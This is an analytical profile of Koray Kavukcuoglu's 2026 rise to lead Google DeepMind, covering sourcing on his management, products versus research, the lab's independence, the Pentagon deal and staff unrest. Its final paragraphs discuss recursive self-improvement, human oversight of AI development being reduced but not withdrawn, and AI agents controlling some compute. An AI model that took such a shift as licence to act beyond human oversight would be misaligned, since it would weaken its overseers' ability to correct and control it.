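Kavukcuoglu now oversees the development of the Gemini models, "Frontier AI research", the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers, according to Pichai's and Hassabis's memos. Hassabis will advise him on models and research from London and spend more time on Isomorphic. He also plans to work on strategy for AGI and its effects on society, and will have few direct reports, an Alphabet spokesperson told Cai.

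Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and did not inherit "a stand-alone CEO title" (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). However, a Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind. If a project's leader and the head of the laboratory disagreed today, as they did over AlphaFold, Kavukcuoglu rather than Hassabis would make the decision.

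The change may have been smaller in practice than on paper. The Information wrote that day that Kavukcuoglu, not Hassabis, had "really" been running DeepMind day to day. The article cites no source for this, but the memos support it. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending a lot of his time on outside engagements, and Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". Before the merger, when Kavukcuoglu was head of research, Hassabis was still closely involved in the laboratory's projects.

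Google also limits Kavukcuoglu's final say. At a meeting on 6 August, he and Hassabis told staff that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure, two people told Cai. Another source said that Brin, who has no executive title, had been using his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards particular areas. Google told Nolan that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

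Neither memo mentions Legg or the safety teams. As head of the whole unit, Kavukcuoglu is presumably now ultimately responsible for any safety team within it, even if Dragan or someone else manages the work. It is less clear what happened to the people who had worked under Dean, Vinyals and the others who left. Some of them had been unusually free to pursue research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately announce plans for their teams or projects.

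## What colleagues and journalists say about his influence

Most published opinions of Kavukcuoglu date from after June 2025, when he became Google's chief AI architect. Only two are known from his years as head of research. The earlier is from Hassabis, who called him a key contributor to many of DeepMind's biggest breakthroughs in a December 2019 post. Hassabis was Kavukcuoglu's boss and was presenting his own leadership team, so he had reason to be generous.

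When the Royal Academy of Engineering elected Kavukcuoglu a Fellow in 2022, its citation credited him with "the managerial skills needed to run a large and very successful research organisation". It also praised his technical knowledge and his work in several fields, including deep reinforcement learning and the use of AI on real-world problems. His papers had been cited more than 100,000 times by then, but he wrote them with many others, and the count is little evidence of how he ran a laboratory.

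The Academy also credited him with improving the "ethical discourse and processes" of AI research. This is the only known claim from those years about his effect on the field's culture, and the citation gives no example. Such citations are meant to honour new Fellows, so they leave out failures and disputes.

No researcher who reported to him before the merger seems to have described him publicly by name, so little is known about how he chose between projects or what he was like to work for in those years.

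### The engineer and the fixer

Yann LeCun, who supervised his doctoral work in New York, calls Kavukcuoglu a great engineer who picked up rare skills in research management as he rose, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*, which paraphrases LeCun and doesn't date his remark. LeCun saw his engineering at first hand, but was presumably judging his management from a distance, because Kavukcuoglu became a manager later, at DeepMind, where LeCun never worked.

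Pichai was warmer still when he announced the handover, calling Kavukcuoglu a world-renowned expert in his field and writing that Google DeepMind was in good hands, according to Samanyolu Haber's *Google'ın yapay zeka biriminde Türk mühendise kritik görev* (2026). But Pichai had just appointed him, so praise was to be expected.

The best-sourced description is the 2025 profile in The Information, for which the reporter Erin Woo interviewed nine current and former Google employees who had worked with him directly. She concluded that over the previous two years he had become the "indispensable fixer" for Google's AI models. Part of the job was "managing the big egos at Google DeepMind". Those two years began around the time of the merger, so the profile mostly describes his work helping to run Gemini, not his earlier time as head of research.

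Fixing is a way of setting priorities at a laboratory short of chips. Someone who handles enough requests like Brin's, for chips and staff, can shape the research programme without announcing a new direction.

Woo also gave him some of the credit for Gemini's rise "from also-rans to the top of industry leaderboards". But in August 2026 Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. Kavukcuoglu had been supervising model development for at least a year by then, so anyone who credits him with the rise should also count the decline against him, though in both years the rankings also depended on rivals' releases and the work of a very large staff.

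Nolan quotes nobody on what Kavukcuoglu is like to work with, and the employees who spoke to Nolan said more about other leaders. One engineer described Brin as "incredibly hands-on" but said they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. A former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen". Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited the headquarters in Mountain View, California.

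### Research and products

The handover led some journalists to expect the laboratory to focus more on products. Cyprus Mail, drawing on Reuters, reported that senior executives at Google Cloud had welcomed the change. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells AI to other companies, is Google's main source of income from AI.

A single anonymous source reported this welcome. The report is believable, since Kavukcuoglu had already been working with Cloud more closely than Hassabis had. But it shows what those welcoming him hope to get from him, not whether he will take people or chips away from long-term research to provide it.

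Kavukcuoglu himself thinks the two aims belong together. Google DeepMind's notes for the podcast episode of 19 November 2026 list "why real-world products are essential to building AGI" among the topics. The likely reasoning is that a general assistant, unlike an Atari game, has no score to show whether it is improving. Its users provide a rough substitute, because they bring tasks that no researcher would have thought to test and show whether an answer was useful by accepting it, correcting it or giving up, while sales help pay for the chips.

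He made a related argument to the *Financial Times* in an interview published on 29 November 2026. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the interview, reports his view that Google stays competitive by designing its own chips, building its own data centres and putting its models into its own software. He also said, without giving user numbers, that Neon, a Gemini model released on 18 November, had set single-day usage records in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's coding tool.

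Neon shows how far commercial needs now shape the models. Google offers Carbon for hard problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen for quick everyday tasks, and Neon for work in between. Developers pay $3 per million tokens (pieces of text) they send to Neon and $15 per million it returns.

The main objection is that customers reward a laboratory for what they want now, which may draw it away from what will matter next. Google's trouble with coding is a good test of this objection. The engineer who dated the neglect of coding to the summer of 2025 told Nolan that Google was then preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, rivals moved ahead in coding and in agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with many steps. Three engineers blamed this for the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which had missed three release dates by August 2026. Google acknowledged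 that it needed to improve in coding and agents.

Search and chat were product goals, so attention to existing products seems to have held back an important ability. But coding tools are products too, and Google might have noticed the problem sooner if it had focused more on programmers as customers. The episode supports the narrower criticism that Google listened to the wrong customers. It also weakens the idea that working on products automatically guides researchers towards AGI.

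Kavukcuoglu's interest in applications predates Gemini. WaveNet reached Google Assistant in 2017, and the Academy praised his work on real-world problems in 2022. Describing him as "turning" DeepMind towards products therefore overstates how much he changed, though perhaps not how much the laboratory did.

Research outside Gemini has continued since he took over. Between September and November 2026, the company used its podcast to present WeatherNext 3 (a weather forecasting model), AlphaGenome 2 (which reads DNA), and work that uses AI to study the brain. These projects almost certainly began under Hassabis, so whether Kavukcuoglu starts others like them will be a better guide to his priorities. Figures on how he divides computing power would also help, but Google doesn't publish them.

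### The laboratory's independence

Nolan reports that staff in London were shocked to hear about the handover at the end of their working day. They wondered whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted. An engineer familiar with the internal reaction called it "very mixed", and some employees feared that Hassabis would eventually leave the company.

Hassabis had been DeepMind's chief executive, and nobody inherited that title. Three anonymous DeepMind engineers took this to mean that Google was partly absorbing the laboratory into the rest of the company and moving power from London to Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and said that many people were upset by Hassabis's departure from the post and by "losing some of the separation from Alphabet and identity as DeepMind".

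Google disputed that power was moving to Mountain View. A spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

Both sides could be right, because they are partly talking about different things. Research autonomy means DeepMind's scientists decide what to study and how, but they could have that and still have no say over who buys the results. The engineers were also worried about who decides what happens to the laboratory's work, and about its standing inside Google.

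In April 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June and named the deal as the trigger. He had spent months arguing against it inside the company and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean.

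In May a group of London staff began a campaign for a union, partly to regain some influence. Nolan traces the campaign to February 2025, when Google dropped from its AI principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. After the handover, some employees worried that American managers would be harder to negotiate with.

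Google dropped the weapons commitment and signed the Pentagon deal while Hassabis was still chief executive. Having a founder in charge in London did not prevent either decision, and Kavukcuoglu's later promotion can't explain them. His rise looks more like one result of Google's tightening control than its cause. It may still make it easier for Google to tighten control further, since he answers only to Pichai and, unlike Hassabis before him, is not the laboratory's chief executive.

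Control has shifted in both directions. The Next Web writes that after Google's image generation failed embarrassingly in 2024, Hassabis demanded more power and got it, which strengthened London for a time. There is also a commercial case for the reversal, since Google was late with its best model and losing well-known researchers. One engineer told Nolan that Google's usual response to something that isn't working is "a huge reorg".

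The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that people close to DeepMind suspected that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had fallen out and that Kavukcuoglu had outmanoeuvred him. The Next Web, which relayed the claim, calls it "informed speculation" and adds that Google has not responded to it. Officially, Hassabis chose to return to science, and the news site Semafor reported that he had been handing over Gemini and the consumer products for about a year. A slow handover fits a voluntary departure, but it would also fit a rivalry that he was gradually losing. Nobody has published evidence of anything Kavukcuoglu did to bring about the departure.

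### What he said in autumn 2026

Kavukcuoglu's first interview after taking over was with Jessica Lessin, founder of The Information, at a conference in San Francisco. They discussed Google's AI strategy and when autonomous systems would arrive, according to The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*. In a later Google podcast, listed on Google's *Be in the know of what’s next*, he described DeepMind's progress from its early reinforcement learning to Gemini.

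Google's position had improved by the time of the *Financial Times* interview. It had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, an average of one every 12 days. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu attributed the better models and faster releases partly to recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to help build its own successors. A model writes code, helps design experiments and analyses the results, and the resulting better model helps with the next round.

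According to Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, one of the new models, AI writes more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with roughly 75 per cent AI involvement rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. But about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If the 91 and 88 per cent figures cover the same changes, at least 79 per cent of those changes were largely AI's work and also needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

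These numbers support his claim that AI does much of the work, but they don't measure how much faster the work goes. Google had other reasons to speed up. Its parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and Google had begun training Gemini 4 by August. It had also made coding a priority after falling behind. Programmers would pay for a model that coded better, and DeepMind's researchers could use it to build the next one.

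He told the newspaper that Google's long-term goal was still to be the first to build AGI. This continues the founders' aim from 2010, but researchers have not agreed on an exact definition of AGI, so a claim to have built it first would be hard to judge.

He said that people would continue to oversee the process to reduce the risk of losing control of systems more capable than humans. 羅 reports him as saying that human oversight would not be withdrawn completely, which would still allow much less of it. Control is already shifting from people to AI. In 2017 DeepMind's team leaders decided which projects got more resources, after reading their researchers' reports. By November 2026 AI agents controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).
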